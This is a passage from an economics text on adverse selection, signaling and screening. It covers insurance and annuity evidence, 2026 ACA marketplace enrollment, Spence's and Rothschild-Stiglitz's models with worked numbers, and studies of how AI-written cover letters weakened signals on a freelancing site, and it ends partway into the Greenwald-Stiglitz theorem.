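Hendren also suggests why companies that sell annuities do not reject applicants. An annuity costs the seller most when the buyer lives a long time, and few people can know in advance that they will be among the longest-lived. Sick people differ from one another more than healthy people do. Someone who has had a stroke may know a great deal about how bad it was, whereas a person in good health has little reason to expect an exceptionally long life.

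Chiappori and Salanié found no private information among French drivers, but they tested only drivers to whom insurers had been willing to sell. A test on customers leaves out the people insurers turn away, and in Hendren's three markets those people had the most private information. Such a test can therefore find no problem in a market where hidden information has kept many people from buying insurance.

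### Why many markets survive

Large gains from trade can keep a market open, and so can owners who sell for reasons unrelated to quality. In Akerlof's example, where quality runs from 0 to 2 and a unit of quality is worth $10,000 to an owner and $15,000 to a buyer, no cars sell. Some would sell if one owner in five were moving abroad and had to sell at any price.

At a price of $10,000, the cars for sale are the fifth whose owners have to leave, with an average quality of 1, and the worse half of the others, with an average of 0.5. The average over all the cars for sale is two-thirds, which is worth exactly $10,000 to a buyer, so the market settles at that price and 60 percent of all cars sell. Because buyers can't see quality, the owners who have to leave still get only $10,000 for cars that would be worth $15,000 on average to someone who could.

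Dealers at Genesove's auction had to exchange good cars as well as bad ones, because the cars that customers traded in rarely matched the cars the dealers could sell. Genesove points out that if dealers had come only to take advantage of the bidders, there could have been no trade. He also notes that they could have inspected cars properly by trading with a neighbor instead. They accepted ninety-second inspections because an auction brings together so many buyers and sellers.

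Sometimes the people who buy insurance are better risks than those who don't. This advantageous selection can cancel out adverse selection in the same market. *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) documents an example in American long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes. People who thought they were likely to need a nursing home were more likely to need one and more likely to have the insurance, which is adverse selection. But people who took precautions, such as wearing seat belts and getting preventive health care, were also more likely to have the insurance, and less likely to need a nursing home. Overall, insured people entered nursing homes no more often than uninsured people, so a positive-correlation test would not have detected that buyers had private information.

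The effect was stronger in Medigap, private insurance that covers costs Medicare leaves to the patient. *Sources of Advantageous Selection* (Fang, Keane and Silverman, 2008) found that people with Medigap had medical expenses about $4,000 lower than people without it. Among equally healthy people, those with Medigap had expenses about $2,000 higher, as one would expect if insurance encourages people to use more care. So the buyers must have been healthier to begin with. Cognitive ability was an especially important reason, along with income and education, but willingness to take risks was not.

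Advantageous selection keeps a market open but does not make it efficient. The last person to buy costs more to insure than the average buyer, so a price that covers average cost is less than the cost of insuring that person. As a result, some people buy insurance that costs more to provide than it is worth to them.

Insurers also narrow the information gap through underwriting. They ask about health, order medical tests and set prices accordingly, but they do not always use everything they know. Finkelstein and Poterba, in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using Unused Observables in Insurance Markets*, looked for facts about British annuity buyers that companies ignored when setting prices, but that predicted both how much insurance people bought and what they later cost. One such fact was where a person lived. This is stronger evidence of selection than a positive correlation between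 coverage and cost, which differences in people's preferences can hide or distort.

A mandate keeps good risks in the market. Britain used to require people with certain pension savings to turn much of the money into an annuity, and Finkelstein and Poterba report that selection into this compulsory market was about half as strong as in the voluntary one. Massachusetts has penalized residents without health insurance since 2007. In *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015) found that premiums and average costs in the state's individual market fell, and they estimated the gain from reduced adverse selection at 4.1 percent per person.

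Inertia can have the same effect by accident. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large company where many employees stayed in their old health plan even after better options became available. He estimated that reducing this inertia would improve each person's choice at given prices, but would also separate healthy and sick employees into different plans and double the loss from adverse selection.

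### The American insurance marketplaces in 2026

The Affordable Care Act, a US law from 2010, created marketplaces for people who buy their own health insurance. Insurers there must accept everyone and may not charge sick people more, so they cannot use underwriting to protect themselves. Since 2019, people have faced no federal penalty for going without insurance. The marketplaces depend heavily on subsidies to keep healthy people in. Most customers pay a limited share of their income for a standard plan and the government pays the rest, so healthy customers have little reason to leave when sick ones push up premiums.

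Congress increased these subsidies in 2021, and the increase expired at the end of 2025. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that the number of people with paid-up coverage fell by 12 percent, from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. The average customer's monthly payment rose by 58 percent, from $113 to $178. It would have risen more if many people had not switched to plans that cover less. According to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026), the average deductible, the amount patients pay before most coverage begins, rose from $2,759 to $3,786.

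KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) notes that the Trump administration attributes the drop in enrollment to its work against fraud. Differences between groups of customers suggest that price played a large part. People with incomes just too high for the remaining subsidies made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but 27 percent of the decline. New Mexico, which fully replaced the lost subsidies with state money, was the only state where paid-up enrollment grew, by 14 percent. Paid-up enrollment fell by almost a third in Ohio and Oklahoma. The administration's plan to remove 760,000 enrollees as fraudulent dates from September, so it cannot explain a drop that had already happened by February, though earlier checks may have contributed.

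Healthier people seem to have been more likely to leave. Adults aged 18 to 34 made up just over a quarter of sign-ups in 2025 but accounted for 46 percent of the decline. *Emerging 2026 ACA Data*, an analysis by the actuarial firm Wakely of insurers with nearly 80 percent of the market, shows that average risk was 6.3 percent higher in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, while enrollment was 12 percent lower. If departures caused the entire increase, the people who left had about 54 percent of the earlier average risk.

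That is probably too low. The share of customers who made any claim rose by only 0.2 percent, and it should have risen more if those who left were mostly people who hardly use health care. The scores were already high in 2025, and they also depend on how doctors record diagnoses. Fraud checks can also raise the average risk without any adverse selection, because they remove enrollees who do not exist and so have no illnesses.

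The marketplaces have shrunk but not unraveled. Wakely expects average enrollment in 2026 to be 19 to 23 percent lower than in 2025, which would still leave millions with coverage. ABC News' *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period* (2026) reports that premiums will rise by another 13 percent on average in 2027. Cynthia Cox of KFF attributes that increase mainly to higher health care costs and the market power of hospitals. It will affect people without subsidies most, and the healthy people among them have the most reason to leave.

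## Signaling: how the informed side proves its quality, and what happens when the proof gets cheap

Akerlof's car owners could only sell their cars or keep them. The owner of a good car would gain from proving its quality, but a spoken assurance does little to convince buyers, because the owner of a lemon can give the same one. A promise to pay for every repair in the first year is more convincing, since it would cost the owner of a lemon much more. Economists call this signaling. The informed side takes a costly action, which reveals its quality because the action would cost more if that quality were low.

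Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the idea for job applicants. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, and may not find out for some time afterwards, so Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer does see an applicant's education, age and sex. Spence calls features that applicants can change, such as education, "signals", and those they can't, such as age, "indices". Applicants need not think of themselves as signaling. They get as much schooling as the wages on offer make worth the fees, time and effort.

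### Spence's example

In this example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker only *y*/2. Schooling here teaches nothing useful, so it affects wages only through what employers infer from it.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with schooling of at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Pay doesn't rise with schooling below *y\** or beyond it, so each worker chooses either *y\** or none.

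- A less able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − *y\** with it, and goes without if *y\** is more than 1.
- An able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and gets the schooling if *y\** is less than 2.

Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently. If employers require 1.5, they find that everyone who meets the requirement produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, which confirms their belief. Spence defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that employers' own hiring keeps confirming.

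A schooling requirement of 1.1 or 1.9 would confirm employers' beliefs equally well, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria. There are also pooling equilibria, in which both types get the same schooling and employers cannot tell them apart. Suppose half of the workers are able, so the average worker produces 1.5. Employers pay 1.5 to workers without schooling and believe that only schooling of 1.2 or more proves ability. An able worker who got 1.2 would earn 2 but keep only 1.4 after paying for the schooling. So nobody gets any schooling, and employers never see anything that contradicts their belief.

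In another pooling equilibrium, all workers get schooling that doesn't help employers tell them apart. Employers pay 1.5 to workers with schooling of at least 0.4, and 1 to the rest. After schooling costs, less able workers who meet the requirement keep 1.1 and able workers keep 1.3, so both groups meet it. All workers would be better off without the requirement, but any worker who ignored it alone would get only 1. Spence points out that this could happen even if schooling cost both groups the same.

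Employers may also hold different beliefs about groups they can tell apart. In one of Spence's examples, men need schooling of 1.1 to earn the higher wage and women need 1.9, although both groups have the same ability and schooling costs. After paying for schooling, able men keep 1.45 and able women only 1.05. The difference can last even if no employer is prejudiced, because employers judge women by their experience with other women, which keeps confirming the higher requirement.

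### Which equilibrium to expect

A model with so many equilibria predicts little, so later researchers looked for reasons to rule some out. They usually conclude that the two groups separate at the lowest possible cost. In Spence's example, less able workers get no schooling and able workers get a level of 1, which is just enough that less able workers no longer gain by copying them.

Economists call this the Riley outcome, after *Informational Equilibrium* (Riley 1979). Riley studied a market with a continuous range of qualities, in which buyers look for profitable new offers. There is exactly one equilibrium if buyers take their rivals' reactions into account, but none if they assume that their rivals will not respond, because some new offer can then always upset the existing ones.

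Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, considered what employers should believe when an applicant does something that nobody does in equilibrium. Under their intuitive criterion, employers should rule out any type of worker who would be worse off taking the unexpected action even if employers interpreted it as favorably as possible.

For example, suppose employers require a schooling level of 1.5 and an applicant arrives with 1.1. A less able worker would not choose 1.1, because even a wage of 2 would leave them with 0.9, and they can get 1 without any schooling. An able worker would keep 1.45 at that wage, compared with 1.25 from meeting the requirement. Employers should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. The same reasoning undermines every requirement above 1.

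It also undermines pooling. If half of the workers are able and nobody gets schooling, everyone earns 1.5. An applicant with schooling of 0.6 must be able, because a less able worker would keep at most 1.4, which is less than the 1.5 earned without schooling, while an able one could keep 1.7.

Noldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, examine an objection to the Riley outcome. If only able workers enroll in school, employers can identify them on the first day of school and should hire them at once. But then less able workers would enroll too, and the signal would fail. In their model, employers can make offers throughout a worker's schooling. They find that the outcome approaches Riley's as offers become more frequent, under a stricter rule about beliefs than the intuitive criterion.

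A harder problem is that the Riley outcome does not depend on how many of the workers are less able. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives the example of used cars. Even if 99 percent are good, their owners must offer long warranties to set them apart from the other 1 percent. With Spence's numbers, if 99 workers in 100 are able, everyone could earn 1.99 without schooling, but in the Riley outcome able workers keep only 1.5 and the others get 1.

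The intuitive criterion leads to this result because it compares each unexpected action with the wage of 1.99 and treats that wage as fixed. But the wage for workers without schooling falls once able workers start to get some. Less able workers then have more reason to copy them, and the schooling requirement rises to 1. Joseph Stiglitz was an early critic of this step. Kreps and Sobel describe an alternative rule, proposed by Mailath and colleagues in 1993, that selects pooling, and they find pooling more reasonable when less able workers are rare.

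### How a signal can inform and still waste resources

In the Riley outcome employers know who is able, but in Spence's example this knowledge does not increase output. If half of the workers are able, average output is 1.5 with or without schooling. Able workers each spend 0.5 on schooling, which averages 0.25 across all workers, or a sixth of total output. After paying for schooling, able workers keep 1.5, the same as if nobody had signaled, and less able workers get 1 instead of 1.5.

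If the requirement is higher than 1, able workers lose as well, and employers learn nothing more. Able workers can gain from signaling only if they are a minority, because the average wage they would otherwise earn is then lower. Much of their gain comes out of other workers' pay.

Spence accepts that signaling has value when it helps employers put the right people in the right jobs, and that judging how wasteful it is depends on what other ways of sorting people are available. In *Reconsidering Spence*, Perri (2014) returns to a version of the model in which signaling improves this matching. The result may be efficient signaling, inefficient signaling or pooling, depending on the share of able workers.

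The improvement in matching has to be large to justify the signal, because a higher wage for able workers also gives less able workers more reason to imitate them. Suppose an able worker produces 2 in an ordinary job and 2.5 in a job reserved for people known to be able. The requirement must then be 1.5 to keep less able workers out. Meeting it costs each able worker 0.75, more than the extra output of 0.5. If the reserved job raised output to 4, the requirement would be 3, and each able worker would spend 1.5 to produce an extra 2.

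### What happens when imitation gets cheaper

For a signal to separate people, it has to cost able workers less than it costs the others. Making it cheaper for everyone in the same proportion changes nothing that matters. If schooling became half as expensive for both groups in Spence's example, able workers would need twice as much of it to stand out, and would still spend 0.5. But if it becomes cheaper only for less able workers, able workers have to spend more:

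| Cost of one unit to a less able worker | Least schooling that separates the groups | Cost of that schooling to an able worker | What an able worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | none | – | – |

As imitation gets cheaper, a signal can become more wasteful before it stops working. When the signal costs less able workers 0.6 per unit, able workers spend 0.83 instead of 0.5 to give employers the same information. When it costs both groups the same, the signal cannot separate them, because any requirement that deters less able workers also deters able ones.

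A signal stops working sooner if there is a limit to how much of it people can show, as with a test on which nobody can score above 100 percent. Noldeke and van Damme add such a limit to Spence's example and keep his original costs. Suppose half of the workers are able and nobody can get more than 0.6 units of schooling. All of the able workers and two-thirds of the less able ones then get 0.6 units, and employers pay each of them 1.6. After the cost of schooling, able workers keep 1.3 and less able workers keep 1, although everyone would have earned 1.5 if nobody had signaled.

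### Evidence on diplomas and schooling

People with more education earn more on average. That could be because schooling makes them more productive or because it reveals that they already were. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations with ordinary data on education and pay, so some have compared people with about the same skills but different credentials.

One such credential is the GED, an American certificate for people who left high school without a diploma. The fees were at most about $50, so the main burden was probably the effort of preparing for and taking almost eight hours of tests. In 1990 some states set a higher pass mark than others, so some scores earned a certificate in some states but not in others. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, compared the earnings of people with such scores, allowing for differences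 in pay between states.

They found that the certificate raised the annual earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent. This estimate applies only to people who barely passed. They found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts, which they call a puzzle. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that the certificate has minimal value in the labor market.

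An ordinary high school diploma also seems to add little to earnings by itself. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared workers who had barely passed the exam required for a diploma with workers who had barely failed it. The two groups should be almost equally skilled, so any difference in their earnings should come from the diploma. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of a difference. In an earlier version with the same title and data from Florida and Texas, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out an effect on earnings of more than 5 or 6 percent.

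These results do not show that employers ignore education. Employers may have other ways to judge someone who nearly earned a diploma, and years of schooling may still impress them. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2019) studies Norway, where new laws made people stay in school longer. If employers know that the law kept a worker in school, they have no reason to take the extra schooling as a sign of ability, so any rise in pay should reflect higher productivity. If they do not know, the rise also includes the value of the signal. The paper uses this difference to estimate that the return to education is 7.9 percent, of which 70 percent comes from productivity and 30 percent from signaling.

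### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Studies of diplomas compare people with and without a signal. Generative AI let researchers see what happens when a signal suddenly becomes easy to imitate. Applicants used to have to read a job posting and spend time writing a cover letter tailored to it, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They used a language model to score how closely each letter was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the application. Before language models came into wide use, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30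 to $250. Tailored letters took more effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job, much as Spence's model would predict.

After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored letters, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

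Language models may also have changed how productive freelancers were and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models, then simulated it without signaling. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

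The other information employers had about freelancers, including their reputation on the website, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price.

However, the total gain to employers and workers fell by only 1 percent. Wages fell by 5 percent and workers' gains by 4 percent, while employers' gains rose slightly because lower wages made up for less able workers. Freelancers also saved the time they used to spend on letters. The less able freelancers, who now got more of the work, could do it at lower cost. The market therefore did not unravel, and employers filled only 1.5 percent fewer jobs. The loss could be larger if able freelancers left the website, as owners of good cars withdraw from Akerlof's market.

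Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed more than 5 million cover letters sent on the same website, Freelancer.com, before and after April 19, 2023. On that date, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and the gains were largest for freelancers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored. So the tool helped most with imitation, as in the lower rows of the table above.

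The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52 percent after the tool arrived, and the correlation with getting a job offer became negative. Tailoring lost value even for freelancers who still wrote their own letters, because an employer who cannot tell which letters come from AI has reason to discount all of them. The drop was larger among experienced employers, perhaps because they knew the usual applicants well enough to notice the change.

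Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and reputation scores, which summarize a freelancer's past work on the website, rose by 22 percent. A record of completed jobs is much harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers lack one, so the change may favor established freelancers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though they call this result preliminary because their data end in September 2023. The finding fits the small total loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

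They could not fully isolate the tool's effect, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable general-purpose model, a month earlier. To separate the two effects, they compared freelancers who had access to the tool with those who did not, and assumed that the effect of GPT-4 had settled by then. This limitation affects their estimates of how much the tool helped its users more than it affects the finding that tailoring lost value.

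Effort spent on editing may still help freelancers get hired. Most freelancers who used the tool sent its letters with little or no change. When a freelancer spent one standard deviation longer than usual on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average rate for letters written with the tool. The editing may have improved the letters, but freelancers may also have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best.

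### How AI help can make a working signal more expensive

Letters on Freelancer.com lost much of their information, but they also took less effort to write. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI help can do harm even if employers can still tell exactly who is able. When imitation is easier, able applicants have to produce more to stand out, and the extra work can exceed the work AI saves.

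Suppose an AI tool lowers the cost of each unit of the signal in Spence's example, including editing time and computing power, from 1 to 0.30 for less able applicants and from 0.50 to 0.25 for able ones. Any given letter now costs everyone less. But able applicants need 3.33 units instead of 1 to stand out, so their total cost rises from 0.50 to 0.83, while employers learn the same thing as before.

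Companies that sell AI help can profit from this. In Vaccari's model, a company may want to improve its tool for less able applicants because able applicants will then buy more help to stay ahead. A monopoly may also earn the most by selling to less able applicants who want to blend in. Able applicants then write their letters without AI, and employers cannot tell the two groups apart. Competition between companies with the same tool lets employers tell the groups apart again, although signaling may then use more resources than under a monopoly.

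Vaccari assumes that a better letter is useful only as a signal, so the model would overstate the waste where AI help also improves the work that people are hiring for. Vaccari also shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Applicants in the model can also prove their ability in a way that is harder to imitate with AI, such as a supervised work trial. Longer trials do not always leave employers better informed. If a rule requires employers to offer them, a monopoly selling AI help with application letters may switch from helping able applicants stand out to helping less able ones blend in. But if a trial is demanding enough to deter less able applicants on its own, able applicants can prove themselves without an impressive letter, and nobody needs to buy help with one.

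## Screening: how the uninformed side sorts people by the contracts they choose

In Spence's job market, applicants choose their schooling first and employers respond. In insurance, the company usually moves first, offering policies without knowing which customers are bad risks. If it offers a cheap policy with little cover and an expensive one with full cover, careful people may choose the first and reckless people the second. Economists call this screening. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) found that when insurers compete this way, the good risks end up with too little insurance, and sometimes the market has no equilibrium.

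Suppose everyone has $100 and may lose $64 of it. High-risk people have a 50 percent chance of losing it, and low-risk people have a 25 percent chance. People know their own risk, but insurers don't. The utility of a sum of money is its square root, so $100 gives a utility of 10 and the $36 left after a loss gives 6. Without insurance, a high-risk person has an expected utility of 8, which is as good as $64 for certain. A low-risk person has an expected utility of 9, which is as good as $81 for certain.

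Insurers in the model care only about average profit, and competition drives that to zero. If they could see each customer's risk, they would sell full cover to high risks for $32 and to low risks for $16. Whatever happened, high risks would then have $68 and low risks $84. Compared with having no insurance, that is a gain of $4 for high risks and $3 for low risks.

### Why one policy for everyone cannot last

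Suppose one customer in ten is high-risk and all insurers sell the same policy, which pays $44 after a loss and has a premium of $12.10. A high-risk customer costs the insurer $22 on average and a low-risk customer $11, so the policy breaks even.

A rival now offers $34 of cover for $9. To a low risk, the new policy is as good as $82.94 for certain, compared with $82.66 for the old one. To a high risk, the new policy is as good as $75.25 for certain, compared with $77.58 for the old one. Only the low risks switch, and the rival makes 50 cents on each. The other insurers keep only the high risks and lose $9.90 on each.

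The same thing can happen to any pooled policy. The odds of a loss are even for a high risk and one to three for a low risk. If both hold the same policy, the high risk is willing to give up three times as much money when there is no loss to get an extra dollar after a loss. So there is always a slightly smaller policy at a slightly lower premium that low risks prefer and high risks do not. A rival that sells it gives up a little premium but avoids the high risks. Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*, describes this as skimming the cream from the pool. A profitable pooled policy is no safer, because a rival can offer the same cover for less.

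### The menu that separates the two groups

If there is an equilibrium, the two groups must therefore buy different policies, and each policy must break even. High risks get full cover for $32. Low risks would like full cover for $16, but high risks would buy that policy too, and each of them would cost the insurer twice what they paid. So insurers have to limit how much cover they sell at the low-risk price of 25 cents per dollar. The last two columns of this table show the certain sum that each group would find as good as each option.

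| Cover at the low-risk price | Premium | Value to a low risk | Value to a high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | $81.0 | $64.0 |
| $10.5 | $2.6 | $82.0 | $68.0 |
| $20 | $5 | $82.7 | $71.3 |
| $44 | $11 | $83.8 | $78.7 |
| $64 (full) | $16 | $84.0 | $84.0 |

High risks can get $68 for certain by buying full cover at their own price. Insurers can therefore sell low risks only about $10.50 of cover, a sixth of the possible loss, before high risks want the same policy.

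Only the low risks lose from this arrangement. They gain about $1 from insurance instead of $3, while high risks get what they would have had in a market of their own. High risks have nothing to gain by admitting what they are, although Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if they did, low risks could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

A monopoly would also use a menu, but for a different purpose. If it could see everyone's risk, it would sell each customer full cover at the highest premium they would pay. *Adverse Selection in Insurance* (Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra, 2023) explains that a monopoly that cannot see risk limits the cover it offers to low risks, while high risks again get full cover. If it sells to both groups, it has to charge high risks less than they would be willing to pay, to keep them from taking the smaller policy. High risks then benefit from the presence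 of low risks, which they do not under competition.

The competitive menu works only if customers can't buy several small policies. A high-risk customer who bought $10.50 of cover from each of six insurers would have $63 of cover at half its fair price. Rothschild and Stiglitz argue that insurers prevent this in at least some markets, because many policies are void if the customer has another one, or pay only for losses that no other policy covers. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2022), in *Competitive Nonlinear Pricing under Adverse Selection*, survey markets in which people can secretly buy from several sellers. They find that only one outcome could withstand the entry of new sellers, and that some customers subsidize others in that outcome.

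A menu of policies can separate customers who do not know their exact risk, as long as they differ in some way that affects both their risk and their choice of policy. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's example, people who sometimes drink too much may know that drinkers have more accidents on average without knowing how drink affects them personally. The British annuity buyers that Finkelstein and Poterba studied also sorted themselves by their choice of policy, although the company did not limit low-risk customers to a small amount of cover.

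### Why there may be no equilibrium

Rothschild and Stiglitz define an equilibrium as a set of policies that each at least break even and that no insurer can profitably add to if its rivals leave theirs unchanged. Only the separating menu can meet this definition, but it may not.

Suppose again that one customer in ten is a high risk, and an insurer offers everyone full cover for $17.70. Customers who buy it have $82.30 for certain, which both groups prefer to what they get from the menu. They all switch to the new policy, and the insurer makes a profit because the policy costs it $17.60 per customer. But the new policy pools the two groups, so a rival can profit by attracting the low-risk customers away. Whatever insurers offer, one of them can gain by offering something else.

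Both groups prefer full cover at a break-even price to the menu whenever fewer than about one customer in eight is a high risk. The menu can also fail when high risks are more common, because a pooled policy with partial cover beats it if they make up less than about 16.5 percent of customers. An insurer that sells two policies and uses the profit on one to pay for losses on the other can beat the menu at up to about 23 percent.

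The problem is therefore worst when bad risks are rare, even though hidden information might be expected to matter least then. Low risks would lose little by sharing a policy with the few high risks, but they still get only $10.50 of cover from the menu. Pooling is also more attractive if the two groups have similar risks, or if people strongly dislike bearing risk. If risk varies continuously across customers, some people always have risks close enough to be worth pooling, which is why Riley found no equilibrium of this kind in that case. His later survey adds that such an equilibrium can exist if enough of the lowest-quality people would otherwise stay out of the market, because an offer meant to pool the lowest types would also attract those people.

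Rothschild and Stiglitz could not find a simple intuitive explanation for why equilibrium fails. They suggest that a new policy often makes money only because the existing policies sort the customers, and that the insurer introducing it ignores that those policies and the sorting they do may disappear.

### What insurers expect their rivals to do

Several researchers have tried to restore equilibrium by changing what insurers expect of each other. In 1977, Charles Wilson proposed that an insurer expects its rivals to withdraw any policy that its own new offer makes unprofitable. In the example, this assumption protects the pooled policy with $44 of cover. If a rival drew away the low risks by offering $34 of cover for $9, the pooled policy would become unprofitable and the other insurers would drop it. The high risks would then buy the rival's policy too, raising its average cost to $9.35.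 The rival foresees this loss and does not enter.

An equilibrium of Wilson's kind always exists in the basic model. It is the separating menu if that menu passes Rothschild and Stiglitz's test, and otherwise the pooled policy that low-risk customers like best. Rothschild and Stiglitz call the idea "a peculiar halfway house" because it assumes that insurers respond to a new rival by dropping policies but never by adding them. They also doubt that a small firm in a competitive market would consider how the whole market will respond to one new policy.

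Miyazaki (1977), in *The Rat Race and Internal Labor Markets*, kept Wilson's assumption but let each firm offer a set of contracts in which profits on some make up for losses on others. He was writing about employers, who could then break even overall while paying individual workers more or less than they produce. In the insurance example, insurers sell high risks full cover for $23.11, losing $8.89 on each. Low risks pay $11.29 for about $41 of cover, which is 99 cents more than it costs. They are still better off than with the separating menu, because the better deal for high risks makes them less tempted to buy the low-risk contract, so insurers can sell low risks four times as much cover.

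Without Wilson's assumption, a rival would sell only the profitable policy and leave the losses to others. *A Game Theoretic Foundation of Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection* (Netzer and Scheuer, 2012) models the withdrawal explicitly by letting firms leave the market after they see each other's offers. If leaving is free, many outcomes are possible, including some in which firms make large profits. Only Miyazaki's outcome remains possible when leaving has a very small cost.

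Riley assumed, contrary to Wilson, that rivals add policies and don't withdraw them. An insurer considering full cover for everyone at $17.70 would then expect a competitor to respond with $34 of cover for $9. The low risks would leave, and the insurer would lose $14.30 on each remaining high risk. This threat deters every pooled offer, so the separating menu survives however few high risks there are. *Other Equilibrium Concepts* (1999) argues that such assumptions matter because each one describes a market with a particular structure.

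Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection*, model insurance without assuming that insurers forecast their rivals' reactions. Insurers and customers take prices as given, much as in Akerlof's market, but every possible policy has a price. If people buy a policy, its price equals the average cost of covering them. A policy that nobody buys has no such average, so to price it Azevedo and Gottlieb imagine a few extra customers who buy every policy and never make a claim, then let their number shrink to zero. The price of an unsold policy then falls until some real customer is just willing to buy it. If that customer would cost at least as much as the price, no insurer has reason to enter.

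In the example, the price of $44 of cover would fall to about $21.63. High risks are just willing to buy it at that price, but insuring them costs $22 each, so it stays unsold. Low risks would buy it only at a much lower price. A large insurer could cut its price straight to that lower level and win the whole market, which is how the menu collapsed before. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that their outcome can arise from competition among many insurers too small to do this.

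With one customer in ten a high risk, the four approaches give these results:

| Assumption about insurers | Cover for low risks | Value to a low risk | Value to a high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals add policies (Riley) | $10.5 | $82.03 | $68.00 |
| Rivals drop losing policies, with no subsidies between policies (Wilson) | $44 | $82.66 | $77.58 |
| Rivals drop losing policies, with subsidies (Miyazaki) | $41 | $82.70 | $76.89 |
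| All take prices as given (Azevedo and Gottlieb) | $10.5 | $82.03 | $68.00 |

The choice of assumption matters far more to the high risks than to the low risks, although the low risks' cover changes more. Azevedo and Gottlieb acknowledge that the separating menu, like the Riley outcome in the job market, does not depend on how rare the bad types are. They do not claim to settle which outcome is more reasonable in the two-group example. The main advantage of their approach is that it always gives an equilibrium, even when customers differ in several ways at once, such as their health, their dislike of risk and how much care they take when insured.

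Other researchers have kept Rothschild and Stiglitz's rules and asked what insurers would do if no fixed set of policies is stable. *Characterization and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance* (Farinha Luz, 2014) finds that they would choose at random among pairs of policies in which one subsidizes the other. The market might instead cycle. In a job-market model by Georg Noldeke and Larry Samuelson, described in Riley's survey, less able workers get the costly signal one period and drop it the next, as employers keep adjusting wages to what they last saw.

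Dionne and colleagues conclude that economists still don't agree on how to model equilibrium in these markets. They say this matters for policy because the benefit of requiring people to buy a minimum amount of cover depends on whether the market would otherwise produce Miyazaki's contracts or the separating menu. Azevedo and Gottlieb simulate such a rule in a health insurance market with many kinds of customers, where everyone must buy a policy that covers at least 60 percent of expenses. About 85 percent of people buy exactly the minimum. Healthy people who used to buy less cover must now buy the minimum policy, which lowers its price. Some people who had more generous cover switch down to it, but the rule still makes consumers considerably better off overall.

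## The Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem: why markets with imperfect information can almost always be improved

Wilson's minimum price for used cars and Azevedo and Gottlieb's minimum insurance cover both improve on what competition produces, and neither requires the government to know any individual's hidden quality or risk. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved more generally in 1986 that, in almost any competitive economy with hidden quality, hidden actions or missing insurance markets, some tax or subsidy could make everyone better off, provided the government can also compensate those who would otherwise lose.

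The theorem contradicted many economists' belief that a market with imperfect information would be efficient once they allowed for the cost of collecting information. Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that nobody had proved this belief.

### Taxing one good and compensating everyone

Their model contains households, firms that the households own, and a government that can tax goods and pay or charge each household a fixed sum. Its only difference from the textbook economy is a variable *z*, which stands for anything that affects people or firms and depends on what they all do, but that none of them can control alone. In a used-car market, *z* is the average quality of the cars for sale. An owner who offers a good car raises the average slightly but has no reason to consider this effect.

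The economy starts without taxes. The government then puts a small tax on one good, and pays or charges each household whatever amount keeps it exactly as well off as before. *R* is the money the government has left. If *R* is positive, the government can share it out and make everyone better off, so the original outcome was not constrained Pareto efficient.

Suppose the government puts a tax of ten cents on each of the 1,000 loaves a day in the earlier bread example. Buyers pay six cents more per loaf and bakeries receive four cents less. If nobody changes what they buy or bake:

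- Buyers need $60 a day in compensation.
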